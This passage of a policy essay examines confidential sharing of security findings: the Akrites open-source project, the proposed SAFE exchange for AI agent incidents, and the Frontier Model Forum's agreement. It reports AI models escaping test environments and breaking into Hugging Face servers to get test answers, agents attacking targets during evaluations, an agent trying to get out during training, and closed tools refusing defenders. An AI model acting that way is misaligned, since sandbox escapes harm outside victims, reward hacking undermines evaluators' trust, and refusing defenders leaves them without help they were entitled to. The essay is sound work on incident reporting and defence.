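One person who replied to Corbet thought this was true only of the easiest flaws, and that once maintainers have fixed those, a finder needs to know the project well and guide the model carefully to get more than a list of harmless imperfections. Another wanted flaws kept private briefly so that maintainers could look for similar mistakes elsewhere in their code. A third agreed with Corbet and suggested publishing every flaw immediately, with a trial fix.

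Robinson's 30% figure partly supports both sides. If it means that 300 of every 1,000 reports repeat an earlier one, the other 700 describe different flaws, most of which had only one reporter, and that is some support for embargoes. However, the figure covers about two months and leaves out people who reported flaws elsewhere, as well as attackers, who don't report what they find. Robinson also told TFiR that after a public model finds something, it may be only hours before somebody else can discover it. An embargo lasting weeks would make little sense for a flaw like that, though a few days to prepare a patch might still be worthwhile.

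### Export controls and private exchange

The Export Administration Regulations restrict the transfer of certain American technology to foreign countries and organisations. Published technology is generally outside these rules, so open-source developers in the United States can post code to a public repository without checking the nationality of everyone who might read it.

An engineer who sends unpublished technical details to a private group may not have this protection. The Linux Foundation's *Best Practices for Open Collaboration Communities* warns that a private exchange may not count as "publicly available" and recommends keeping technical conversations public. The risk is greatest when a participant is on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Huawei, which is on the list, has a seat at CoSAI, but no Chinese company is among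 Akrites' founders.

A separate exclusion covers work on standards. Engineers may share some unpublished information while they develop a standard that will be available to everyone, and the foundation advises them to record which standard each exchange relates to. This exclusion could help a group drafting a format for vulnerability reports, but it would be difficult to apply to the reports themselves or to patches, since neither are standards.

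The Linux Foundation suggests that projects consider publishing their discussions of a security report once a fix is available, but it does not make this a condition of hosting. Linux is itself a Linux Foundation project, and its kernel security team keeps its discussions confidential permanently. Akrites' founders have promised to return fixes to the original projects but have not promised to publish the discussions behind them.

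The legal risk to Akrites is probably modest. The regulations also exempt vulnerability disclosure from their controls on technology for developing intrusion software, so a report to the people responsible for fixing a flaw has some separate protection. Export law gives a host a reason to keep embargoes short and publish afterwards, but it does not bar the host from having a confidential team.

### Early access for paying members

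Saini objected that companies were fixing open-source software first for organisations that could pay. The clearest example is Athena, a coalition that Chainguard launched ten days before Akrites. Members submit unpublished findings through an encrypted portal and choose who may see each one and how long to withhold it. Chainguard then supplies its customers with fixed versions before the flaws become public. Lightwell, a $5 billion project from IBM and Red Hat, sells subscribers fixes for the older software versions they still run, although Red Hat also submits those fixes to the original projects.

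The companies justify the arrangement by saying that attackers can turn a published patch into a working exploit within hours. Saini thought this was "not obviously wrong", but proposed two measurements to show how much the arrangement disadvantages everyone else: the time between a member receiving a fix and that fix reaching the public repository, and the proportion of findings that ever lead to a public fix. None of the companies publishes either number.

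Saini did not discuss Akrites, which has a nonprofit host and has not offered its members fixed software as a product. But Akrites and Athena overlap. Chainguard, IBM and Red Hat are founders of Akrites, and SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites* noted that many other founders were also on Athena's list.

The founders' stated goals also make early access likely in some form. They intend to judge Akrites by how many systems have installed a patch, and to help operators of critical infrastructure before attackers can strike. Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's chief information security officer, wants fixes to reach real systems before adversaries can turn disclosures into exploits. It is hard to see how Akrites could do this without telling some operators before the public. JPMorganChase and Citi, both members, would be natural candidates. Members of linux-distros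 are not allowed to give their customers this kind of head start.

Akrites could reasonably warn a power company or a hospital first, since many people would suffer if attackers exploited a vulnerability before it was patched. But that reasoning supports choosing recipients by the harm an attack would cause, and a small hospital that cannot spare an engineer may need the warning more than a large bank does. Akrites could answer much of the objection by publishing its rules for early access and Saini's two figures.

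The same problem is harder with governments. The founders want to align with government efforts, and Gold Eagle is due to include the Department of Defense. A ministry that learns of an unfixed flaw can protect its own systems, but an intelligence agency within it may want to exploit the flaw. Robinson has promised to share information worldwide as flaws become public, but he did not say in the TFiR interview whether any government would hear about them earlier.

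### Who decides that a project has no maintainer

The fiercest argument was over the founders' promise that Akrites would act as "maintainer of last resort" for important software that nobody maintains. Eli Schwartz, a Gentoo developer, had heard that Akrites would take over any project that did not fix its flaws "fast enough". Schwartz was angry that companies that had failed to fund volunteers for 20 years would now copy the volunteers' projects and carry on without them. Perez (2026) quoted the complaint and asked where Akrites had said this.

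Wheeler (2026), who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, pointed to the Akrites announcement, which says the team takes on only packages with no active maintainer and sends fixes back to other projects "on maintainers' terms".

Somebody still had to decide what "active" meant. The developer Sebastian Pipping asked how many weeks without a fix, or without any activity in the repository, would make a maintainer inactive. Kroah-Hartman (2026) suggested that Akrites might use a method Alpha-Omega had published for spotting abandoned software, but the suggestion does not commit Akrites to using it. A volunteer who has finished a small library and rarely needs to change it could look inactive by some measures.

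Shepherd (2026) objected that a licence may let anyone modify a project and release the result but forbid them to use the original name, and that the licence still applies after the maintainer goes quiet. Rainbolt (2026) replied that Akrites could choose another name, as the Linux Foundation did with Valkey, its copy of the Redis database. As an example of why the role might be needed, Rainbolt cited cJSON, an unmaintained library for handling a common data format. AI tools had found many flaws in it, and every program that used it would stay vulnerable unless someone fixed them.

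Renaming deals with most of the legal problem, but it does not restore trust. Bachmeyer (2026) considered this kind of support legitimate and similar to what distributions already do, but thought Akrites had acted in a hostile way. Maintainers have good reason to be suspicious when strangers announce that a project needs new people in charge. Bachmeyer recalled the attacker known as "Jia Tan", who became a co-maintainer of the compression tool xz-utils after a campaign of complaints that nobody was maintaining it properly, and later planted a back door in it.

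Demi Marie Obenour, whom Bachmeyer was answering, explained why companies might want the arrangement anyway. They need someone to guarantee a fix within a set time, which a lone volunteer who takes holidays cannot do, even for good pay. Jeremy Stanley, whose message Allbery (2026) quoted, said that the people with the skill and standing to assess reports in private are already busy, so the problem is not directly one of money. If Stanley is right, the engineers that members lend may be more useful than their fees, provided that maintainers come to trust them.

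### Hazards without a patch

Akrites covers flaws in open-source software, so it would not have accepted the jailbreak that Barton-Cooper sent to SpaceXAI. Its process also needs a maintainer to work with and a patch to release.

Evidence of a dangerous capability comes with neither. If two developers reported that their models could help with the same step in making a pathogen, a confidential team could notice the match, and each developer could add safeguards. But the team might never reach its last stage, publication.

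## SAFE, a proposed confidential exchange for AI incidents

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposed system through which companies would confidentially report cases where an AI agent broke into somebody's computers or nearly did. The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition that NVIDIA launched in July 2026, published the draft for comment on 4 August. Unlike Akrites, SAFE would be useful even when there is no code to patch, because it would produce lessons that companies can apply, such as a safer way to seal off a test environment.

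The Alliance became a Linux Foundation project in September. Its home page is titled *AI security has to be built in the open*, so its proposal for a confidential exchange is unexpected.

### The Alliance and its case for openness

The Alliance started on 27 July with about two dozen members and eight days later had more than 120, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Members include cloud companies, banks, security firms and AI developers such as Cohere, Mistral and SpaceXAI. In *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed the group, and expected a neutral host to make other companies more willing to contribute.

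Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not joined the Alliance by 4 August, and in late October NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* listed none of them as partners. The list is incomplete, since it omits BlackRock, which SiliconANGLE counted as a member, but the Alliance would probably have publicised any of the three joining. They are unlikely to object to the Linux Foundation as host, because all three helped found Akrites there. They may object instead to the Alliance's founding statement, which warns against leaving the defence of infrastructure to "a few opaque systems", since they mostly sell closed models.

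The Alliance argues that people came to trust open-source software because they could observe how it worked, and that defenders likewise need to be able to inspect AI systems. It says defenders should also be able to adapt those systems and run them on their own machines, so that no single supplier can cut them off. The argument covers the whole agent, including the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* points out that several smaller models in a good harness have often outperformed a larger model in recent evaluations.

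The Alliance's main example is an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to get the answers to the test. According to NVIDIA, closed AI tools then refused to help Hugging Face investigate because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions.

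This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they control. Programmes such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber could stop closed models from refusing verified defenders, but the victim would still have to send its logs to an outside company. It is weaker evidence that open models are safe overall. NVIDIA acknowledges that people can remove safeguards from open models and replies that closed models carry risks too, which is true but does not show that the risks are equally large. NVIDIA also sells the chips these models run on, so it benefits when more companies run their own models.

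Members have also contributed tools. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* lists Garak, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for prompt injection and data leaks, and Cedar, an Amazon language for writing rules about what an agent may access. Any company with a chatbot can use Garak to find weaknesses before attackers do, though attackers could use it too.

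The case for openness applies to tools such as scanners. It doesn't require a company to publish the logs of its own accidents, so an Alliance member can consistently want both open scanners and confidential incident reports.

### Which events count

Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the drafting of SAFE. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would agree to report any incident in which an AI system:

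- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information; or
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation.

The draft adds that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A developer would have to report a break-in even if the model or its testers believed the target was a simulation. This closes a loophole, because the incidents that prompted the proposal happened during tests. Ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that three of its models had attacked targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

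Members would also report certain near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. A plausible candidate is an incident at Alibaba that Justin Philip Flores described in a reader's comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. A firewall caught an agent called ROME trying to get out during training. The team assumed this was an ordinary security problem until it compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. Alibaba reported the incident as an anecdote in a much longer paper, and the press did not notice it for months, although other developers could have used the warning sooner.

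The list leaves out a lot of AI risk. A chatbot that gives a researcher instructions for a chemical weapon has not broken into anything, so Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI doesn't fit any of the three categories, even though the company is an Alliance member. A developer that finds in a sealed test that its model can help make a pathogen would not obviously have anything to report either. SAFE would receive evidence of a dangerous capability mainly when a model had used that capability on a real computer system.

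### What the reports would contain

A member would have to preserve a detailed record of each incident. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists prompts, traces of the agent's actions, tool calls, logs, configurations, model and safeguard versions, credentials, human approvals and a complete timeline. The review would then examine the model's tools, monitoring and staff as well as the model itself, and whether a supplier had undermined a safeguard the developer relied on. For example, a cloud company might have connected a supposedly isolated test network to the internet.

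The draft suggests possible recommendations for preventing unintended access to real systems. Companies could block all of an agent's outside connections except those to approved targets. Someone other than the team running the test could check that the environment is isolated. Software could monitor the agent's actions in real time and stop it automatically whenever its permissions are unclear. SAFE could publish advice like this, along with reusable tests and detection rules, without naming the company whose accident prompted it.

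The records behind the advice are much more hazardous. A full trace of an agent breaking into a server is nearly a set of instructions for repeating the attack, at least until someone fixes the vulnerability, and a thief can use credentials until their owner changes them. One file could contain both an unfixed vulnerability and a demonstration of a model's hacking skill, and other people might be able to reproduce that skill long after the vulnerability is fixed.

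### Who would read them

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises independent governance, so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. Developers, business customers, independent researchers, cloud providers and operators of critical infrastructure could take part. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers".

The organisations with a say in SAFE would not necessarily be the ones that read its reports. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, a commentary from an AI company, lists an independent holder for the data among the things SAFE lacks. The number of readers greatly affects the risk of a leak. If each reader had a 0.1% chance of leaking a report, the overall risk would be about 11% with one reader at each of 120 organisations, and about 0.5% with a review team of five. A small team would also make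 it easier for a company to report an embarrassing failure without showing it to competitors.

Some information would leave the exchange even if members objected. The company whose system the agent entered must be told, as must customers whose data may have leaked. The draft also preserves existing legal duties. According to TinyFish, it provides that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so a court could order a company to hand over records it kept for SAFE.

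### An incident on 2 November 2026

Suppose a developer is testing a coding agent on Monday 2 November 2026. The agent gets out through a misconfigured firewall, enters a hosting company's server and copies some files, including data belonging to the developer's customers. The developer notices the same morning. The table combines the deadlines in Axios, TinyFish and Cybersecurity Dive, on the assumption that every period starts that Monday.

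| Due | Step | Period and qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 November | Tell the hosting company | As soon as possible |
| Thursday 5 November | Tell the customers | 72 hours, if there is a "credible" exposure of their data |
| Friday 6 November | Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days |
| Wednesday 2 December | Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints" |
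| Sunday 31 January 2027 | Give an update on the repairs | 90 days |

An agent could enter a server in November without anybody noticing until January. If the reporting periods ran from the intrusion, the developer would have missed most of the deadlines before it knew there was anything to report. Starting them at discovery would give a developer that rarely checked its logs more time than a careful one.

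The public report has the broadest exception. If the agent got in through a flaw that the hosting company has not fixed, publishing the method on 2 December would help attackers, and the developer would have a good reason to wait. A lawyer worried about a lawsuit might also attribute the delay to a legal constraint. Since the developer is supposed to publish the report, it would presumably be the first to decide whether an exception applied.

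Gabriel Accascina, the former United Nations official who wrote *Safe for Whom?*, wants exceptions to be narrow, documented, open to review and time-limited. Under Accascina's proposal, the company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but could not decide alone whether publication was safe. This would make SAFE more like the private linux-distros list, where reporters accept a fixed time limit before they send anything.

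The deadlines look achievable. Flores dates Hugging Face's detection of the OpenAI intrusion to Thursday 16 July. Counting from then, a confidential report would have been due on Wednesday 22 July, but OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, so SAFE would not have sped up the first announcement. It would have contributed later, through the preserved evidence, the review and the update on repairs.

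Even four business days could be slow for other developers. According to Flores, Anthropic did not examine its logs until OpenAI's disclosure. If that is right, the disclosure led Anthropic to discover three incidents of its own, which is some of the best evidence that an exchange like SAFE would be useful. It also suggests that SAFE should send members a short alert as soon as it receives a serious report, without waiting for the full analysis.

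### Confidential reports under public rules

The Alliance is drafting the rules for this confidential system in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can read the text, open an issue or propose new wording, as the Linux Foundation has asked people to do. An attacker who reads the draft learns which records a company should keep, but nothing about any particular incident.

Public drafting has already produced useful criticism. Accascina noticed that the proposal includes no international public institution, and TinyFish noticed the missing legal protection. If the five companies that led the drafting had agreed on the rules among themselves, outsiders might not have learned about either gap until companies began sending reports.

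The public repository would be unsuitable for the reports themselves, so SAFE needs a separate system with its own access controls. SAFE could have one while hosted by the Linux Foundation, as Akrites shows. Choosing who should run it is harder, because the Alliance's members are the companies most likely to have incidents to report.

### How NASA persuades pilots to report

SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from pilots and others about mistakes and near misses. Accascina once filed a report after flying into a corner of the restricted airspace around a busy airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, so Accascina heard permission to enter when the controller had said to stay out. Nothing bad happened, but the same misunderstanding in heavier traffic could have caused a collision.

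Accascina's report went to NASA, which cannot punish pilots, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* explains that NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees a report and gives the reporter proof of filing. A pilot who reports promptly gets limited immunity from penalties for an accidental violation. NASA also publishes a database and a safety bulletin that any pilot can read. According to TinyFish, there have been more than a million reports and no breaches of a reporter's identity.

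SAFE would copy the confidentiality and the public lessons, but not the protection from penalties. Axios confirms that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, a legal rule that shields companies that come forward. The Linux Foundation could not grant one, because only legislators and regulators can waive penalties or limit lawsuits.

MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, started an AI incident sharing scheme in 2024. Organisations submit incidents to MITRE, which shares anonymised versions with a group of trusted participants. MITRE does not sell AI models, and an intermediary of that kind is one of the features SAFE still needs. But MITRE is not a regulator either, and removing a company's name from a report does not give the company immunity. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that few people know about coordinators such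 as MITRE, and that the existing channels collect different information under incompatible rules. Another exchange could make this worse unless it can pass reports to the others.

Anonymity is harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. Thousands of pilots might have misheard a controller near a large airport, but only a few companies have models that can break into a well-defended server without help. Even if a report left out the developer's name, describing the model's abilities and the type of test would let people in the industry guess it. SAFE could better conceal developers' identities by waiting until it had several similar incidents and publishing the common lesson, but this would delay the lesson for companies that needed it.

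NVIDIA's Justin Boitano compares the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder because it can observe everything the agent does. Investigators use flight recorders to find out why an aircraft crashed, which is a different part of aviation safety from the reporting Accascina did when he sent NASA a pilot's own account of a confusing radio call. SAFE would ask companies for evidence like a flight recorder's, which reveals far more than a pilot's account, but would give them less legal protection than a pilot gets.

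### Whether companies have enough reason to report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition of an incident that includes events that caused harm and near misses. This definition is broader than SAFE's list because it depends on an event's effects, not on whether an AI system entered a computer without permission. It could cover a chatbot giving someone dangerous instructions, even if the person never used them. SAFE's narrower list is easier to apply, which helps when there is no agreed definition of an AI incident. But including near misses is useful only if companies report them, and near misses are the easiest events for a company to keep private.

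A rough model shows why. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company R in lawsuits, embarrassment and staff time, and would bring it a benefit B. If it keeps quiet, there is a probability q that the incident comes out anyway, at a total cost of H. Reporting is the cheaper choice if

qH > R − B

Suppose R is $2 million, H is $10 million and B is zero. The company should then report if the chance of exposure is above 20%. The Hugging Face intrusion was well above that threshold, because the victim had already detected it. A near miss that only a few of the developer's engineers saw might have a 2% chance of exposure. The expected cost of silence would then be $200,000, a tenth of the cost of reporting. If a safe harbour reduced R to $100,000, reporting would be cheaper than silence even for the near miss.

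Flores makes a similar argument about aviation. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft in the wrong place, so a pilot who stays silent may still face a penalty, and filing a report offers some protection. Nobody outside an AI company has a comparable view of its tests. Flores also doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer of escaped models. Accascina replied only that SAFE would provide a common record, which does not exist now. That is a good reason for the public to want reports, but it does not explain why a company should send one.

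The legal risk could also affect what companies record. TinyFish observes that a list of required evidence partly determines which incidents reach the exchange, because an event without records is hard to report or review. A company that expects its logs to end up in court has a reason to keep fewer of them. SAFE could reduce this temptation by requiring members to log their agents' actions continuously, not just to preserve whatever records exist after an incident.

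NVIDIA is more optimistic. Julien Soriano, its deputy chief information security officer, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Security teams already exchange a lot of intelligence about attacks, but a company sharing an attacker's web address is usually the victim, while a company reporting to SAFE may have caused the damage. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures are better evidence that developers will admit to such incidents, although both involved outside organisations, and incidents that companies successfully hid would not be on record.

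Companies might also join to learn from other members. Accascina prefers to keep reports confidential but make the lessons public, which would weaken this incentive because a company could read the lessons without contributing. Restricting the lessons to members would strengthen the incentive but leave everyone else exposed to mistakes that members already understood. Alerting members early and publishing the lessons later would be a reasonable compromise. Early alerts would appeal less to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which already have a closed channel through the Frontier Model Forum.

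As drafted, SAFE would probably receive reports of serious incidents with an outside victim, since those are hard to hide and often carry other legal duties. It is much less likely to receive reports of the unpublicized near misses that make NASA's system valuable.

### Where the draft stands

SAFE was still the Alliance's current request for comments in early September, a month after publication. There has been no public sign since of a revised draft, formal adoption or a first report. It may be progressing slowly in the repository, as proposals with more than 120 interested organisations often do, but it does not appear to be operating.

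Accascina urged the Alliance to bring in public institutions and countries far from the main AI companies before any pilot. Accascina compared the exchange to the internet's naming system, where private-sector coordination followed an American government paper in 1998 but international oversight wasn't settled until 2016. One possible participant Accascina suggested was the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that already monitors AI incidents. Such a body could help define incidents and distribute the lessons without seeing confidential reports. It could not give a company immunity from an American lawsuit, so the drafters would still need legislators' help to reproduce the bargain that NASA offers pilots.

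## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an American nonprofit through which six large AI developers exchange warnings about their most advanced models. Since March 2025, an agreement has let members confidentially share information about jailbreaks, attackers and dangerous capabilities. The Forum is not part of an open-source foundation, so it doesn't have to keep a public archive, and it has announced no deadline for publishing what its members share.

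The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which also sponsor CoSAI. An Anthropic engineer who finds a jailbreak that also works on Google's models could send it to Google through the Forum, and attackers would not see it. The Forum describes its results only in general terms, so it is hard to judge how often members share information this way.

### A trade association for large developers

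Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023 with a mandate to set up trusted ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's list of announcements. In June 2026, the Forum's executive director listed the same six members for a US House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*), and the membership appears not to have changed since.

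The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. It therefore exists to advance its members' common interests, whereas a charity has to serve the public. Its work can still benefit other people, and it has allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and testing. It also has a policy against lobbying. Meserole told the subcommittee that the testimony would not advocate specific policies, but it did urge policymakers to strengthen existing information channels, which include the Forum's own, before creating new ones.

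### What members may share

The Forum spent about a year working out the agreement with its members' experts and lawyers. During that time it also tried out briefings on work members had published, such as Anthropic's research on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on misuse, and helped alert researchers at the other companies. Published work needs little protection, but the agreement made it possible to share material that a company would not publish.

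All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed the agreement, and contributing information is voluntary. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information. The last column of the table gives invented examples.

| Category | The Forum's examples | What a report might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning | A role-play prompt that defeats several models' safeguards |
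| Threats | Potential attackers, methods of attack, cyber-threat indicators | Internet addresses that a group used while trying to steal a model |
| Capabilities of concern | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, offensive cyberattacks, model autonomy | Test results showing that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen |

The Forum calls dangerous capabilities "capabilities of concern." They include model autonomy, the ability to act for long periods without human direction, because an autonomous model could cause harm without anyone instructing it to.

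A Forum member can warn the others that a model could help with a biological weapon, even if nobody has misused the model and no remedy exists. Akrites and SAFE make little provision for this kind of information.

The agreement is otherwise meant only for large-scale risks to national security and public safety, particularly those that existing channels handle badly. Defamation by a chatbot would presumably fall outside it, as would an ordinary web server flaw, which a developer can report to CERT/CC. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that these limits let specialists get information they can act on without searching through reports of little value.

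### Who receives a report, and what they may do with it

Only member companies may take part in the agreement. The Forum tries to connect the teams that build defences against each risk. Members may use the information they receive for nine safety or security purposes, including testing models, strengthening safeguards, spotting attackers, planning for incidents and creating synthetic training data to close a known safety gap.

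Suppose OpenAI tells the other members that its next model can break into power station control systems. Google may use the report to design a test for Gemini or to watch for users who ask about such systems, but not to plan a rival product.

That line is difficult to enforce inside a company. A set of hacking tasks that measures a model's skill can also train the model to hack better. Even without the tasks, Google's engineers would know that such a model is possible, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms. They would still know this when they returned to their ordinary work.

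The Forum says it has built legal and technical infrastructure for confidential exchange. But its public documents don't explain whether OpenAI's warning would go to all five other members or only to those OpenAI chose, whether the Forum's staff would read it, or whether OpenAI could attach a label like TLP:RED. They also give no time limit for secrecy and don't identify who decides when information may leave the group. Indefinite secrecy makes sense for instructions that will always be dangerous, but less sense for a jailbreak that all six companies have blocked, because developers outside the Forum could still benefit from the warning.

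The Forum's founding mandate includes governments, but the agreement does not. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring what it might share with them. Many developers brief the US government separately, for example through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models. An official there could therefore learn that one company's model helps with a step in making a pathogen without learning that two competitors have found the same thing in theirs. Three such findings would suggest that the next few models from other developers will have the capability too.

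The Forum has published no procedure for independent researchers to take part in the agreement. Barton-Cooper could give a universal jailbreak to one member, but that member would have no obligation to tell the others. SpaceXAI would not be told, because it is not in the Forum.

### What the Forum reports having shared

The main public account of the agreement's results is the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026. It states that members have shared the information the agreement covers, "from security vulnerabilities and jailbreak repositories to enhanced safety protocols", and that this has helped them make their models safer. The word "repositories" suggests that members have exchanged jailbreaks in bulk.

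The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, questions that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a student and a poisoner might both ask how a toxin affects the nerves, and a developer has to decide how much detail a model should give. The Forum plans to distribute some of its tools privately because of their "associated information hazards". In May it said that the first year of sharing had led to concrete improvements across its member companies, but it did not describe any of them.

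Outsiders cannot verify much of this, because the Forum has not published the number of reports, their dates, who sent them or a detailed account of any case. It is unclear whether all six companies contribute regularly or one or two supply most of the material. The examples in the update all concern flaws and safeguards. Members may also have exchanged evidence of dangerous capabilities, since the update says in general terms that they shared covered information, but it gives no example of this.

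FAR.AI's 2026 tests offer a rough outside check on the agreement. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted jailbreaking, while Google's Gemini was easy to jailbreak. All three companies had signed the agreement the year before, so sharing information has not given members equally strong safeguards. It may still have helped. Google could have known about the relevant attacks and decided that blocking them would make Gemini refuse too many harmless questions, or the stronger safeguards may depend on engineering that Anthropic and OpenAI have no duty to share.

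The other event is the intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI announced five days after Hugging Face detected it. According to Flores, Anthropic checked its own logs only after that announcement. If so, either no warning went through the Forum in those five days or Anthropic did not act on one. This evidence is weak, because it rests on a reader's comment and OpenAI may have needed most of that time to work out what had happened. Still, a private channel between developers should be faster than a press release for this sort of event.

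### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's May 2026 brief separates three activities that people often treat as one. Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a chatbot, gets it to write malware and attacks a hospital. The developer would do different things for different audiences:

| Activity | What the developer does | When | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Blocks the account, repairs the safeguard and helps to contain the damage | As soon as it discovers the attack | Its own teams, the hospital and outside specialists |
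| Incident reporting | Files a formal notice, usually because the law requires one | Within a set period | A government authority |
| Information sharing | Describes the jailbreak and the criminal's methods so that others can prepare | At any time, including before an attack | Other developers, and sometimes researchers and governments |

The Frontier Model Forum handles only information-sharing. It stated in slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

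By these definitions, SAFE would be a hybrid. It would have the fixed triggers and deadlines of incident reporting, but companies would report to an industry exchange. The Frontier Model Forum would keep the reporting of most near misses voluntary, because a broad legal duty could overwhelm regulators with minor reports. It also warned against deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause of an incident. SAFE's draft partly avoids that problem because the first report would be due within days and an account of the repairs much later.

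The Forum is also concerned that sharing information might itself create a duty to report it. If telling Google about a near miss meant that Anthropic also had to tell a regulator, Anthropic might tell neither. This concern is sensible, though it comes from the companies that a reporting law would bind. Legislators could address it by basing the duty on the incident itself, regardless of whom the company had told. Anthropic would then have to report a serious incident to the regulator even if it kept the incident from Google.

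### Antitrust law and capability reports

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and regular private exchanges among the largest companies in a market can be evidence of such an agreement or make one easier to reach. The risk depends heavily on what the companies share. Google could learn almost nothing about Anthropic's prices or plans from a jailbreak prompt, but a report on a dangerous capability may reveal how strong an unreleased model is and roughly when it will go on sale. The antitrust risk would be greater still if the six companies discussed whether they should all delay such models, even if a delay was the safest course.

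The Forum says its infrastructure ensures compliance with antitrust law. But Meserole asked for clear guidance on which security information companies can share under existing antitrust and export-control law, so the Forum evidently considers the question unsettled. Export law may matter even among these six companies. Google DeepMind, the listed member, is based in London, and a private report sent there from the United States would lack the protection that published material has.

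### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress has already solved a version of this problem for ordinary cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including antitrust liability, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains. The act covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a server that controls infected computers, and "defensive measures", such as a rule that blocks that server.

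According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, the government also does not have to release the shared information under the Freedom of Information Act, and a company that shares a document does not lose its legal privilege over it. In Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026), Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State says that regulators also may not use the data in enforcement actions. These protections address roughly the fears that the Forum thinks stop companies from sharing.

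However, the Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods, first to 30 January 2026, then to 30 September and then to 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries were asking in early November for the annual defence bill to renew it through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include a ban on government pressure over social media posts.

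A lapse would not make sharing illegal. When the Act first expired, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained that the Act's protections continue to apply to earlier exchanges but not to new ones. People in the industry disagree about how much this matters. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs told Alger that some organisations stopped sharing altogether during the 2025 lapse. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange intelligence on attacks, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he suspected that the uncertainty had put off newcomers. Both accounts could be accurate, since Daniel mostly sees companies that have been sharing for years and whose lawyers are used to it.

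Even if the Act were permanent, it might not protect the Forum's most sensitive exchanges. Congress clearly meant to cover information such as a list of addresses used by attackers. A company could also plausibly describe a jailbreak that makes an AI agent hand over a customer's files as a cyber threat, because it is a way of breaking into a computer system. That argument is much harder to make for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent. It is harder still for test results showing that a model understands pathogens, because they describe the model's knowledge and involve no attack on a computer. Evidence that a model is good at hacking falls somewhere in between.

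Daniel thought the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but wanted Congress to update them. Until it does, companies that share evidence about biological weapons probably have to rely on their contracts and general antitrust law. The same gap could discourage them from telling the government. Meserole asked for clarity about when agencies might have to disclose information that companies give them voluntarily. Nobody should be able to use a records request to obtain a detailed account of how a model helps to make a pathogen. Other exemptions might protect such an account, but a company would want to know that before sending it.

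### The proposed AI information sharing centre

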